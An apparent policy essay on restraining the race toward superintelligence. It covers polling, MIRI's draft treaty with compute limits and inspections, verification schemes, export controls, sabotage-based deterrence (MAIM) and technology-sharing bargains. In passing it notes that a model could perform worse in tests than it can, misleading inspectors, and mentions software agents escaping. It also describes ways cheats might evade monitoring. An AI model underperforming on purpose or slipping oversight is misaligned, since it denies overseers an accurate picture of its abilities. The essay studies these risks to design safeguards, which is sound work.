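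In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults about more powerful AI systems. It found that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until experts have shown it to be safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5 per cent wanted fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, so it had an interest in the result, but the margin is too large for the wording of the questions to explain all of it.

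In April 2023 YouGov asked more than 20,000 American adults whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Sixty-nine per cent said yes and 13 per cent said no. YouGov first told respondents that over 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause, which probably raised support.

None of these questions specified that China would continue developing AI, which is the situation that worries opponents of a pause. All three polls also predate the Hugging Face attack and the warnings of autumn 2026, so opinion may have changed since. The polls suggest that an American president could sign an agreement without angering most voters, but they don't show that voters would punish a president who refused, because people who support a policy can still vote based on the economy or immigration.

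### Acts that would reveal more

A company that wanted restraint could let evaluators publish their findings without its approval and give up its power to dismiss them. This would risk its trade secrets and reputation, but it would also give competitors the early warning that makes joint pacing possible in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The arrangement would be very awkward for a company planning to cheat.

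Giving up part of a lead would be even stronger evidence. Anthropic's delay of a single model is a small step in this direction. To go further, a leading company would have to stop its most advanced research as well, and announce how long it would wait for others to follow. If the others did stop, its behaviour afterwards would best show whether it was careful or merely tempted, because a tempted gambler would then have its best chance to get ahead.

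Companies could also sign a less demanding promise to stop if named rivals stopped and inspectors confirmed it. Signing would be weak evidence that a company wanted restraint, since nobody would have to do anything until everyone else had signed. Refusing would be more informative, because a company that wouldn't stop even on those terms would probably prefer to race, unless it distrusted the inspectors or objected to some other detail.

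Governments could make the same kind of offer. The United States could say what limits it would place on its own companies if China accepted equal ones, and both could propose to open their largest data centres to inspection. Either government could begin with a short trial at a few sites without giving up much military advantage. If the United States made such an offer and China refused even the trial, the case that China is an unconditional gambler would be much stronger. The same would be true of the United States if it refused such an offer from China.

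## Detecting and blocking prohibited AI development

An unconditional gambler won't agree to stop, but other countries may be able to stop it anyway if they find its project early and keep it short of chips. The most detailed plan is a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence until it can be made safe, which they think could take decades. They believe the plan would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in 2025, but admit that the political will was missing.

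The United States and China would lead a coalition of states. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which must decide unanimously, and a technical body would do the daily work. The plan therefore needs the consent of these two countries, where nearly all the leading developers are, but not that of a reckless company or a small state.

### What the draft prohibits

Nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, so the draft limits the number of calculations used in training.

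| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 calculations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 calculations | Banned |
| Training with more than 10^22 calculations, up to these limits | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it first |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 calculations | Allowed |
| Keeping a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

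The main limit is lower than the amount of computation some developers already use for training. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 calculations to train. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not train more powerful successors. Further training has a stricter limit because developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 calculations by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments can't recall them, but they could stop people from greatly improving them.

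Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. An unmonitored cluster of this size would take about a week to perform 10^22 calculations and two years to perform 10^24, so it would be a slow way to break the main limit.

The draft also restricts research that would weaken these rules, including work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to train a model across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips. Research on medical diagnosis or self-driving cars could continue if it didn't advance AI's general abilities.

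States outside the coalition could not normally buy AI chips, or the machines that make them, from its members, but they could rent chips in the members' monitored data centres. Scher and colleagues think outsiders matter because a pause by the United States and China alone might last only a couple of years before someone else caught up. Taiwan, which makes most AI chips, is a special case because many states don't recognise it. It isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the draft suggests a similar arrangement for AI.

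### From a suspicion to an inspection

Suppose a company in a member state hides 1,000 H100s in a warehouse and begins a banned training run. The run would pass 10^24 calculations after about 12 days.

The first sign might be a distributor's sales records, which list chips that appear in no official register. A foreign intelligence agency might also notice that a warehouse uses a surprising amount of electricity. Its government complains to the host government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation is unconvincing, the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the host must let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, other members can watch the site and search anyone who leaves. If the inspectors find the chips, the host must stop the training run. The Council can then demand that the host give up the hardware or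 call for sanctions, and as a last resort members may disable the site by force.

If the Council decided immediately, the inspectors would arrive six days after the complaint. They would be in time only if the complaint came during the first six days of the run. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would reach the limit in 28 hours, before its government had to acknowledge the complaint. The limit therefore has to be far below the level at which a model becomes dangerous, so that a run can break the rules for some time without causing a disaster.

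The Council's decision is the weakest step. If the warehouse were in China or the United States, the suspect's own government could veto the inspection. The draft bases these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which avoids this problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its own council vote against it. A veto would look suspicious, and the other government could still act on its own intelligence, but it would have no inspectors' report to convince its allies.

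### Finding the chips

Under the draft, each member has 120 days to register its large clusters, including their locations and any chip serial numbers. It must update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips count as working until officials confirm their destruction, so that a member can't keep working chips by reporting them as broken. Sales records from chip designers and server makers would help inspectors check that the register is complete.

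A cheat could also hide chips bought before tracking began, or buy smuggled ones. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own about a million H100 equivalents, not counting smuggled chips, so smuggling could add between about 10% and 100% to that total.

No international register exists yet, but creating one would require legal powers more than new technology. Small clusters would be the hardest to find. Under the draft's timetable, officials would find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 within 10 days and those above 100 within 100 days. These deadlines roughly match how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the training limit. The draft also sets a deadline of 120 days for finding all clusters above 16 H100s, but this could take two years.

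Satellites can find the largest sites without anyone's cooperation. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs about seven megawatts for the chips alone, and its buildings, electrical equipment and waste heat are visible from above. Electricity records can reveal the same sites. Governments already have both tools, but neither is reliable for clusters of 1,000 chips or fewer, and neither shows what the chips are doing. A cheat could hide a data centre in a factory that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter. Inspectors would have to visit such factories to rule this out.

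### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can easily recognise a data centre once they are inside. Finding the site and getting in is harder, since a government might delay them or say that the site is a military secret. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews each of the International Atomic Energy Agency's methods as a possible guide for AI. The IAEA monitors nuclear sites around the world with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Governments could send similar inspectors to data centres with today's technology, but they would first have to recruit and train them.

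Cameras and seals can show that nobody has moved a chip, but someone could still use it for prohibited work where it is. The surest remedy is to switch the chip off, which the draft requires whenever inspectors can't tell whether a data centre's work is permitted.

A less drastic remedy is to slow the connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips must exchange much more data to train a model than to run one. A data centre with slow connections could still run models for users but could not train a large one. A cheat could try to find training methods that need less communication, which is one reason the draft bans research on them.

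Inspectors need more advanced tools to catch violations while letting most work continue. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. It reaches this conclusion even on the pessimistic assumptions that developers will learn to train models across many small sites and that training methods will improve quickly.

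One of their schemes works like this:

1. Special equipment in the data centre's network turns the data that passes through it into short codes, which go to the inspectors. A code doesn't reveal the data, but different data would give a different code.
2. The operator later sends the data to a separate data centre that both governments have inspected and guard together.
3. Computers there recalculate the codes to confirm that the operator has sent the real data.
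4. They test the work against the rules and tell the inspectors only whether it passed.

A cheat could escape notice only by tampering with the equipment or sending data around it, so inspectors would need to monitor the hardware continuously. Harack and colleagues think a focused project might build such equipment in as little as several months, but nobody knows how long it would take to install everywhere. Adding new checks to the AI chips themselves would take years. Some chips already have a feature called confidential computing, which lets two parties check a calculation without seeing each other's data, but researchers don't yet know how well it would resist attacks by a state. There is also no publicly known way to secure the shared data centre against such attacks.

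Scher contributed to both the Oxford report and MIRI's claim that a halt was already feasible in 2025. Their apparent contradiction comes mainly from different views about what to sacrifice. MIRI would switch chips off when in doubt, an option Harack and colleagues set aside because it would badly damage a country's AI industry. Governments could therefore enforce a blunt ban sooner than a precise one, but they would lose more of AI's benefits.

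### Whistleblowers and intelligence

A secret AI project needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, and any of them might report it. They could reveal a hidden team or a training run disguised as ordinary customer service. A satellite could detect neither. The draft would protect whistleblowers and their families from retaliation, override their secrecy agreements and offer them asylum. Governments already spy on each other's AI work, but most would need new laws to provide this protection.

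A determined government could choose loyal staff and tell each of them very little. The Soviet Union hid the size of its biological weapons programme for years, though tens of thousands of people worked in it. A secret AI project could be much smaller. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work.

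With so few people involved, inspectors could interview many of them and keep track of where they worked. Governments could also give them other work, as they did for former Soviet nuclear scientists. In 1994 governments set up the International Science and Technology Center to keep those scientists in peaceful jobs, so that they wouldn't sell their knowledge.

Inspectors would still find it very hard to detect a few researchers working on a new idea with ordinary computers. A ban on such research might also fail in court. In 1979 the US government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the government may treat private citizens' own ideas as official secrets.

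### How late detection could come

Research on better methods would gradually weaken any fixed limit on compute. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

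The head of the draft's technical body could immediately lower the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China accepted it.

An agreement can tolerate a delay in detection only if there is still time to respond before the cheat builds a dangerous system. Nobody knows how much compute that would take. Suppose it takes 10^27 calculations today, a thousand times the draft's limit. With MIRI's assumptions about chip speed, and methods that improve threefold each year, a secret cluster would need:

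| H100s in the cluster | To reach the legal limit | To build the dangerous system today | After 3 years of better methods | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | 4 days | 12 hours |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | 6 weeks | 5 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | 14 months | 7 weeks |
| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | 12 years | 16 months |

If it took a month to inspect a site and shut it down, the coalition could discover a cluster of 100,000 H100s as late as three months after it started work and still stop it. Satellites should be able to detect a cluster that size in time. After three years of better methods, the coalition would have less than two weeks to discover a cluster of 10,000, and it could stop a cluster of 100,000 only if officials had found it before it started work. After five years, it would have less than three weeks to discover a cluster of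 1,000, which satellites can't reliably detect. If the dangerous system needed only 10^26 calculations, every time in the table after the first column would be a tenth as long.

In this example, slowing research on methods does more for the agreement than speeding up inspections by a few days.

A delay in detecting violations may make cheating worthwhile, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that can race in secret, even if the delay is too short for a cheat to build something dangerous. An agreement therefore has to catch cheats before they gain a tempting lead, as well as before they build something dangerous.

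### Why a speed limit is harder to verify

Inspectors can check a ban on large training runs by counting chips and calculations. Amodei's ladder of possible agreements with China includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which has no such obvious measure. Sinha objects in The New Indian Express that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Satellites could count the missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union limited in the 1970s, but nobody has built an instrument that measures self-improvement. Amodei concedes that developers might find ways around limits on what goes into AI research.

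Inspectors inside a data centre could do better, because they could see how much data the chips exchanged and so tell training from ordinary use. But a finished model can also help improve AI by writing code or planning experiments, which looks much like its other work. Scher and colleagues considered this much harder to detect than training, but not yet urgent, because the models of August 2025 did not seem good enough at research to matter. If Amodei is right that AI has been speeding up its own development since the summer of 2026, that assumption is out of date. An agreement would then need controls on how companies use the models they already have, which the MIRI team expects to be more intrusive.

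A waiting period, like the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes, would be easier to check than a limit on speed. Inspectors would need to know when a company finished a model and when it first used it for research. Evaluators inside the company could look for both dates, and codes like those in the Oxford scheme could show whether anyone had altered the records. However, the company could keep making progress with its older models during the wait.

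Governments could instead limit how much compute companies use for AI research, but they would have to decide what counted as research. A program that sorts documents for customers, for example, might also prepare training data for the next model.

Inspectors could also test the models. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board that counts safety testing and checks on a system's capabilities as part of verification. But if a model performed worse in tests than it could, the inspectors would underestimate how fast AI was improving.

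### Secrets

Under the draft, a developer has to show inspectors all its code and data before any monitored training run. Some of the inspectors would work for the government of its main foreign rival. They are not allowed to remove data, but they could remember a clever method and describe it at home, which could help the rival catch up.

Armies and intelligence agencies have AI chips too, and would be even less willing to let foreigners examine them. The draft therefore allows less physical access to sensitive sites, but a government hiding prohibited AI development would probably do it at such a site. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from other secret equipment, so that inspectors can visit the data centres without seeing that equipment.

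Their shared data centre would reveal much less than an ordinary inspection, but it would also collect each side's most sensitive data in one place. They suggest putting it in a neutral country, and expect that each side might want to be able to wipe its computers if the site were attacked. Until such a facility works, governments will have to accept either some loss of secrets or some uncertainty about cheating. They might accept uncertainty if cheating would gain a rival little, as they did with biological weapons, but they probably would not if a secret AI project could bring a decisive advantage.

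### Export controls

Even without an agreement, the United States already denies China some of the means to build advanced AI. In October 2022 it greatly widened its restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the machines that make them. Chhabra argued in his Senate testimony that these controls have held back Chinese AI, and that compute is the only major resource in which China lags seriously. China has plenty of researchers, and in 2024 it added more than ten times as much electricity capacity as the United States. But it struggles to make advanced chips in large numbers without the Dutch machines it can't buy.

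Export controls on chips have slowed the growth of China's computing power more clearly than the progress of its models. Chinese companies have far less compute than American ones, yet their best models are little more than half a year behind, partly because of distillation, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. American policy has also wavered. Chhabra urged the government not to sell H200-class chips to China, but Trump has since been willing to sell them.

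Denying China AI chips could make it more willing to reach an agreement. A country with few chips has less hope of winning a race and more to gain from a deal that lets it buy them. Under MIRI's draft agreement, members could buy AI chips if they accepted monitoring.

But indefinite controls could have the opposite effect. China would expect any pause to leave it permanently in second place, which Salib and Goldstein think it would never accept. The controls also give China more reason to develop its own chip industry, though Chhabra believes it wants to be self-sufficient anyway, so they may only speed up that effort. If China succeeded, the United States and its allies would lose much of their power to deny it chips. Controls also encourage smuggling, which leaves more unregistered chips for inspectors to find if the two countries ever reach an agreement.

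Nobody has shown which effect is stronger. China agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel in September 2026 while the controls were still in force, so the controls evidently don't prevent talks. But neither measure required China to slow its AI development. An American offer to relax the controls in return for inspections would be a better test. Without such an offer, China can't end the controls by slowing down, so the controls give it no reason to.

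## Penalties and rewards for those who would race

A penalty can deter an actor willing to gamble only if the actor can avoid it by holding back and expects to lose more from the penalty than it would gain by building AI alone.

### How large a penalty has to be

Let *g* be what a gambler gains by building alone, *d* the chance that the others catch it, and *F* the cost of the penalty. The gambler does better to hold back when:

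*d* × *F* > *g*

In the earlier example of a careful side and a gambler, the gambler gained 0.6 by building alone, on a scale where winning is worth 1. If the others have a 50 per cent chance of catching it, a penalty must exceed 1.2 to deter it. The threshold falls to about 0.67 if the chance is 90 per cent and rises to 6 if it is 10 per cent. These numbers come from invented figures and are not estimates for any real government or company.

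The easiest penalty to impose is for the others to resume racing. In the example, the tempted gambler expects −0.2 from a joint race, while an unconditional gambler that loses nothing by coming second expects 0.2. The next table shows the further penalty each would have to face to be deterred if the others caught it and resumed racing on level terms.

| Chance that the others catch the gambler | Further penalty for the tempted gambler | Further penalty for the unconditional gambler |
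|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 75% | None | 0.4 |
| 90% | None | 0.27 |

If the others have more than a 75 per cent chance of catching the tempted gambler, the prospect of a race is enough to deter it. Deterring the unconditional gambler requires a further penalty, even if the others are certain to catch it.

All these figures hold only if the others can still punish the gambler when they catch it. A state that controlled a superintelligence might be beyond the reach of sanctions and armies, and if it had lost control, there might be nobody left to punish it. Detection therefore counts only if it comes before the gambler succeeds. If half of all detections came too late, a 50 per cent chance of detection would count as only 25 per cent, and the penalty in the first example would have to double to 2.4.

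In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end the nuclear powers' ability to destroy each other. If he is right, other states could still punish the winner of a race. The prize would also be smaller, because the winner couldn't simply dominate them.

Catching a project early also lets the others shut it down. That removes the danger for a while, but it may not deter anyone. If a gambler has an even chance of escaping notice and loses only its costs when it fails, it still expects to gain 0.3 before costs. It will be deterred only if it expects a penalty beyond the failure itself.

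### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known plan for threatening a racing state comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now at Meta. They named their plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

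A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would respond in steps, and could stop whenever the rival backed down:

1. Its spies watch the rival's laboratories and data centres.
2. Its agents secretly spoil training runs.
3. Its hackers attack the project openly.
4. Its missiles or drones destroy data centres.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that such threats would work. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that a state can't easily hide them underground. Most AI companies guard their secrets badly, and only a few factories make the chips. Protecting all of this would take a lot of time and effort, which would slow the project down.

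They also argue that states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, because no great power would let a rival acquire the means to dominate it. MAIM is meant to make those threats more orderly. Governments would agree in advance which acts would trigger a response, build data centres away from cities, and let each other inspect them. If a state expected its bid for superintelligence to fail, it would have less reason to make one, and its rivals less reason to panic.

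The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that victims might not know who had attacked them and that retaliation would be unreliable. The focus on stopping projects answers part of their case, because a spoiled training run sets a project back regardless of who spoiled it.

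### Which act would trigger an attack

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the plan against the usual conditions for deterrence. There must be a red line, an act that triggers the response, and nobody should be able to reach the forbidden result without crossing it. Other states must be able to see when a rival crosses it, and they must have the means and the will to respond. The threatened response must also outweigh what the rival would gain by crossing the line.

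Hendrycks has suggested a red line at fully automated AI research, in which thousands of AI systems design their successors. MIRI thinks this is about the latest point at which a state could react. It also expects developers to approach the line gradually, as AI takes over a little more of the research each month, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. Events since then support this objection. Amodei says AI already helps build its successors, and neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly treated this as crossing a line.

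David Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's draft treaty, fears that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most forecasts it takes months or years, which would leave time to act. They add that a threat can work without an exact trigger. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is. But a nationwide blackout is obvious when it happens, while a laboratory could go from half automated to fully automated research without any visible change outside the building.

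Jason Ross Arnold makes a related criticism in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A government that can't see how far a rival has got may strike too early or too late, and a sudden advance could catch it off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous, but say it would be dangerous in any race for superintelligence. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

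MIRI finds this circular because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, and it needs a believable threat to get the inspections. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but this is close to blackmail and much more likely to start a war.

MIRI would set an earlier threshold for a violation, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states could then see a violation sooner and would have longer to respond. The world would wait longer for some of AI's benefits, as it would under MIRI's draft treaty.

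### What an attack would achieve

Even a successful attack may only delay a project. Engineers can restart a spoiled training run from the last good copy of the model. According to MIRI, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium-enrichment equipment, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In war games, the American and Chinese teams have often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both have carried on at a slower pace.

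Missiles would do more damage, but they could still leave enough chips for a large AI project. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had about 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with perhaps 14 million of them in the United States. If an attack destroyed nine-tenths of the American chips and the government gave the rest to one project, that project would still have more than Anthropic used at the time. If chip factories survived and capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the country could replace its losses in about two years. The effects of attacking the factories would last longer, but most of them are in Taiwan, and such an attack would be most useful years before anyone could be sure of the danger.

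Some critics conclude that MAIM wouldn't deter a determined state. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses its project whether it gives in or suffers the attack, so it may as well keep going. Such a state is a gambler that loses only what it spent when it fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the state to spend money on protection and push it towards less risky research. If it protected its project and refused all talks, other states would also know what it intended.

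But protecting projects can make escalation more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could deter rivals only by threatening missile attacks. Under MAIM, states should therefore avoid protecting their projects so heavily that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation. This is hard to reconcile with preventing the theft of powerful models, because criminals and smaller states can also steal from a laboratory that foreign saboteurs can enter.

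A two-year delay and the prospect of a race it would rather avoid may be enough to deter a tempted gambler. An unconditional gambler would probably accept the delay, so the others would have to keep attacking or threaten punishment beyond the loss of the project.

### Data centres as hostages

The AI Futures Project relies on a similar threat in *AI 2040*, a scenario it published in July 2026. The scenario recommends Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their intervention, it would arrive in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor in *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* that he and his colleagues were "not exactly de-growthers". The plan allows a great deal of economic growth from AI that companies have already developed.

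To discourage cheating, the United States and China would each put some data centres where the other could destroy them. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* describes Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction". If the United States cheated, China could attack buildings near its own border instead of targets in the United States, which might make the threat easier to believe.

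Friedman thinks the arrangement could have the opposite effect. Nuclear submarines stabilise a standoff because they can survive a first strike and retaliate. Exposed data centres would not survive one, so in a crisis each government might seize or destroy the other's for fear of losing its own first. A false alarm could trigger this. Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree to become targets, and Friedman complains that the plan treats them as convenient locations.

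Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a different difficulty. Plan A would pause software improvements from about 2030 but let the number of chips keep growing, so total compute would rise about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the agreement then failed, developers could resume their research with up to 10,000 times as much compute, and AI might improve far too fast for anyone to control.

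One advantage of a large legal supply of chips is that it would make any secret cluster small by comparison. But the plan would then depend heavily on the hostages, because the more compute the two countries have, the more each could gain by cheating, and so the more certain the other's response has to be.

### Technology in return for restraint

Governments can also reward actors for holding back. A reward that stops when inspectors catch a cheat works much like a penalty. If the reward is worth 0.3 and the chance of detection is 50 per cent, the separate penalty needed in the first example falls from 1.2 to 0.9. Inspections are still necessary, because without them a cheat would take the reward and keep building.

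Rewards can make an unconditional gambler prefer a joint pause to a joint race, which the threat of a race can't do. The unconditional gambler in the table expects 0.2 from a joint race and nothing from a joint pause, so a reward for pausing worth more than 0.2 would turn it into a tempted gambler.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a reward of this kind. The name refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power while checking that they don't build bombs. In the model, a leading state and a trailing one can each pay for research, which sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes an accident that harms both. After enough discoveries, one state reaches a breakthrough that brings it a lasting benefit and the other a lasting loss.

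Under the bargain, the trailing state stops its own research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the trailing state an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the bargain, both go back to racing. The trailing state saves the cost of research and still gets better technology. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first. Accidents also become rarer, because only the leader is trying untested technology, and the trailing state receives technology that has already worked.

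Whether both will accept depends on the size of the gap. In one example, each period of research has a 40 per cent chance of a discovery, and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough. The harm from losing is four times the benefit of winning.

| Leader's advantage | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 discovery | The trailing state prefers to race, because it might win |
| 2 discoveries | Both accept the bargain |
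| 3 or more discoveries | The leader stops sharing, because it no longer fears the race |

Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It occurs when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that even a state hopelessly behind would keep doing research. If they are worth less, a state that is far enough behind either accepts the bargain or drops out without one. If they are worth too much, states race however large the gap between them. Ordinary AI products already earn large sums, so real AI competition may be close to that last case, though nobody has measured it in these terms.

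Payments can fail to stop a trailing state from racing even when sharing technology would succeed. A state that accepted regular payments would fall further behind each year, and once it was too far behind to race, the leader could stop paying. The trailing state would foresee this and resume racing before then, and the leader, expecting that, would never start to pay. A single large payment fails because the trailing state could take the money and continue its research. Sharing technology keeps the trailing state close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the agreement.

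The bargain doesn't always need inspectors. Stafford and Trager modeled a version in which the trailing state could do research in secret and keep receiving technology. In some cases it still held back, for example when the breakthrough was probably far off or accidents would be very damaging. In others it would have cheated, so the leader refused to share from the start.

The bargain also removes only one racer and the accidents that racer would have caused. The leader is free to finish, so somebody still builds the powerful system. Stafford and Trager don't include a catastrophe caused by the breakthrough itself, so their result supports an agreement against racing more than it supports a moratorium. China would be the trailing state and might well refuse a bargain that kept it behind. Chinese companies also distil American models, which gives them much of what the leader could offer, so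 an American offer would have to include something they can't copy, such as advanced chips.

### What happened with nuclear power

The nuclear precedent gives this idea some support. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a draft of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that would only have stopped nuclear weapons technology from spreading. Countries without the bomb objected that the treaty divided the world into haves and have-nots and gave them nothing in return. The superpowers then added a promise of "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful uses, and the United Nations approved the text in June 1968. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, over four times as many as have done so.

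Historians and political scientists disagree about how much the exchange contributed. Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, argues that the United States never meant to commit itself to providing civilian nuclear help when it ratified the treaty, and that it shared technology with some countries outside the treaty. Several studies find that countries which received civilian help were more likely to seek the bomb afterwards, but one of them also finds that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Gibbons finds that after India's nuclear explosion in 1974 led most suppliers to require membership, some states joined to get the help.

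Helping a future rival is probably more dangerous with AI than with nuclear power. A country with a power reactor still has to enrich uranium or extract plutonium before it has a bomb. An advanced AI model can write code and plan experiments for its own successor, so giving a country the model may also give it the means to build that successor. Giving it access to a model that stays on the leader's computers would be safer, but the leader could withdraw access at any time, which is the same problem as with money.

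Whether a smaller gap between rivals is safer depends on the model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes fewer precautions when a rival is close behind, so sharing that narrowed the lead would add to the danger. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) summarises a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap raises the risk of disaster between bitter enemies but lowers it between rivals who mind less about losing. Under that model, sharing would help most between bitter enemies, who have the least wish to share.

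### Promising the loser a share

A winner could also promise in advance to share the benefits of superintelligence and leave the loser alone, as Aschenbrenner suggests. If everyone believed the promise, it would reduce the winner's advantage and so make a joint pause easier to keep.

A cheat might not keep the promise, however, and a state with a decisive lead would not need to. The promise is more believable if the state gives up something before it wins. For example, it could deliver chips early, or let other countries own part of the project and keep copies of its models.

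A guarantee can also weaken other incentives to cooperate. When Stafford and Trager cut the harm of losing from 4 to 1 in their example, the trailing state would accept the bargain at any gap, but the leader would always refuse, because it no longer feared losing enough to give something up for peace. In the earlier example of the gambler, making second place harmless even made a joint race better than a joint pause. A guarantee is therefore safer if a state loses it by racing, so that it protects only those who held back.

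### What rivals learn about each other

Both threats and bargains require rivals to learn more about each other's work. Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge often makes a race more dangerous, but Emery and colleagues show that this result depends on the extreme assumption that the team with even a tiny lead in performance always wins.

In one model, two developers compete in a race that depends partly on luck. When they learn how capable they both are, they may compete less if they are far apart, because the race is less tempting, or cut back on safety to get ahead if they are close. The second effect dominates when a small lead settles the race. When the result is less certain, cutting back on safety gains them little, and open information is often safer than secrecy.

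Supporters of MAIM expect a small lead to be decisive once AI does its own research. At that point, inspections that revealed a close race could make both sides less careful. Inspectors could reduce this danger by reporting only whether a country had broken the limits, not how good its models were.

Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In their model, the race becomes more dangerous as more of the overall risk comes from the loser. Losers tend to be weaker developers that take fewer precautions, and each side is tempted to rely on the other to be careful. Punishing only the developer that finishes first would leave much of the risk from losers in place.

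### Fines, lawsuits and licences

Governments have more ways to punish a company than to punish another state. California's law on frontier AI, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more.

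These sums are small next to the money in AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending $1 million on compute and infrastructure about every 13 minutes. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could face a European fine of $1.5 billion, which would cover two weeks of that spending.

The prize makes the gap wider. The lowest estimate that Abraham and colleagues cite is $17.1 trillion a year. If a company expected to gain 1 per cent of one year's total by breaking the rules, and had a 50 per cent chance of being caught, a fine would have to exceed $342 billion to deter it. The European fine is less than a two-hundredth of that, but it could still discourage ordinary carelessness. If skipping a safety test saved a company $500 million, with the same chance of detection, a fine of just over $1 billion would be enough.

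Lawsuits have a similar limit. A company can't pay more than its assets and insurance cover, so the threat of damages beyond that amount doesn't make it more careful. After the worst catastrophe, there would be no court and no one to sue. Judges could compensate by awarding much larger damages for small accidents that could easily have been large ones, such as when software agents escape but do little harm. Legislators could also require developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to check the developers' work.

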